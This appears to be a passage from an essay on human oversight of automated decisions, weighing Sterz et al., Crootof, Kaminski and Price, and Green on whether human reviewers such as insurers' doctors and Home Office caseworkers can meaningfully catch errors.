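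Defenders of human oversight accept much of this evidence but conclude that the conditions need to improve. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that an overseer needs the power to intervene, adequate knowledge of the system and the situation, control over their own conduct, and suitable intentions. Cigna's doctors had the power to approve a claim, but in 1.2 seconds they gained no knowledge of the patient. On this view, the insurer's process failed because it did not give the doctors what they needed, and they might have done well with the files open and enough time.

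*Humans in the Loop* (Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, 2023) adds that a person in an automated process can serve several purposes, such as correcting errors, treating the applicant with dignity, giving reasons, slowing the process down or taking the blame. Lawmakers often fail to say which of these they want. A caseworker whose job is to listen to applicants and give reasons may do it well even if she is poor at catching the software's errors. If her role were abolished because she misses errors, applicants would also lose the person they can explain themselves to.

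The experiments support both sides, depending on the task. Students in the debt-collection trial caught most of the assistant's mistakes because they could compare each answer with a highlighted passage in seconds. Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong for such work. It is much more convincing for omissions in long files, where the reviewer has no passage to compare with the summary and checking takes about as long as working without it.

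Green's proposal would also address a weakness in both the UK and EU rules, which let an organisation describe its reviewers as competent and independent without measuring how many errors they catch. Suppose the Home Office tested its caseworkers on faulty summaries of closed cases. Its claim that they make the decisions would be much stronger if they noticed 80% of the errors, but if they noticed only 20%, it would be hard to call their involvement meaningful. The test would take some staff time and might embarrass the department, but without it applicants bear the risk that caseworkers are missing errors.
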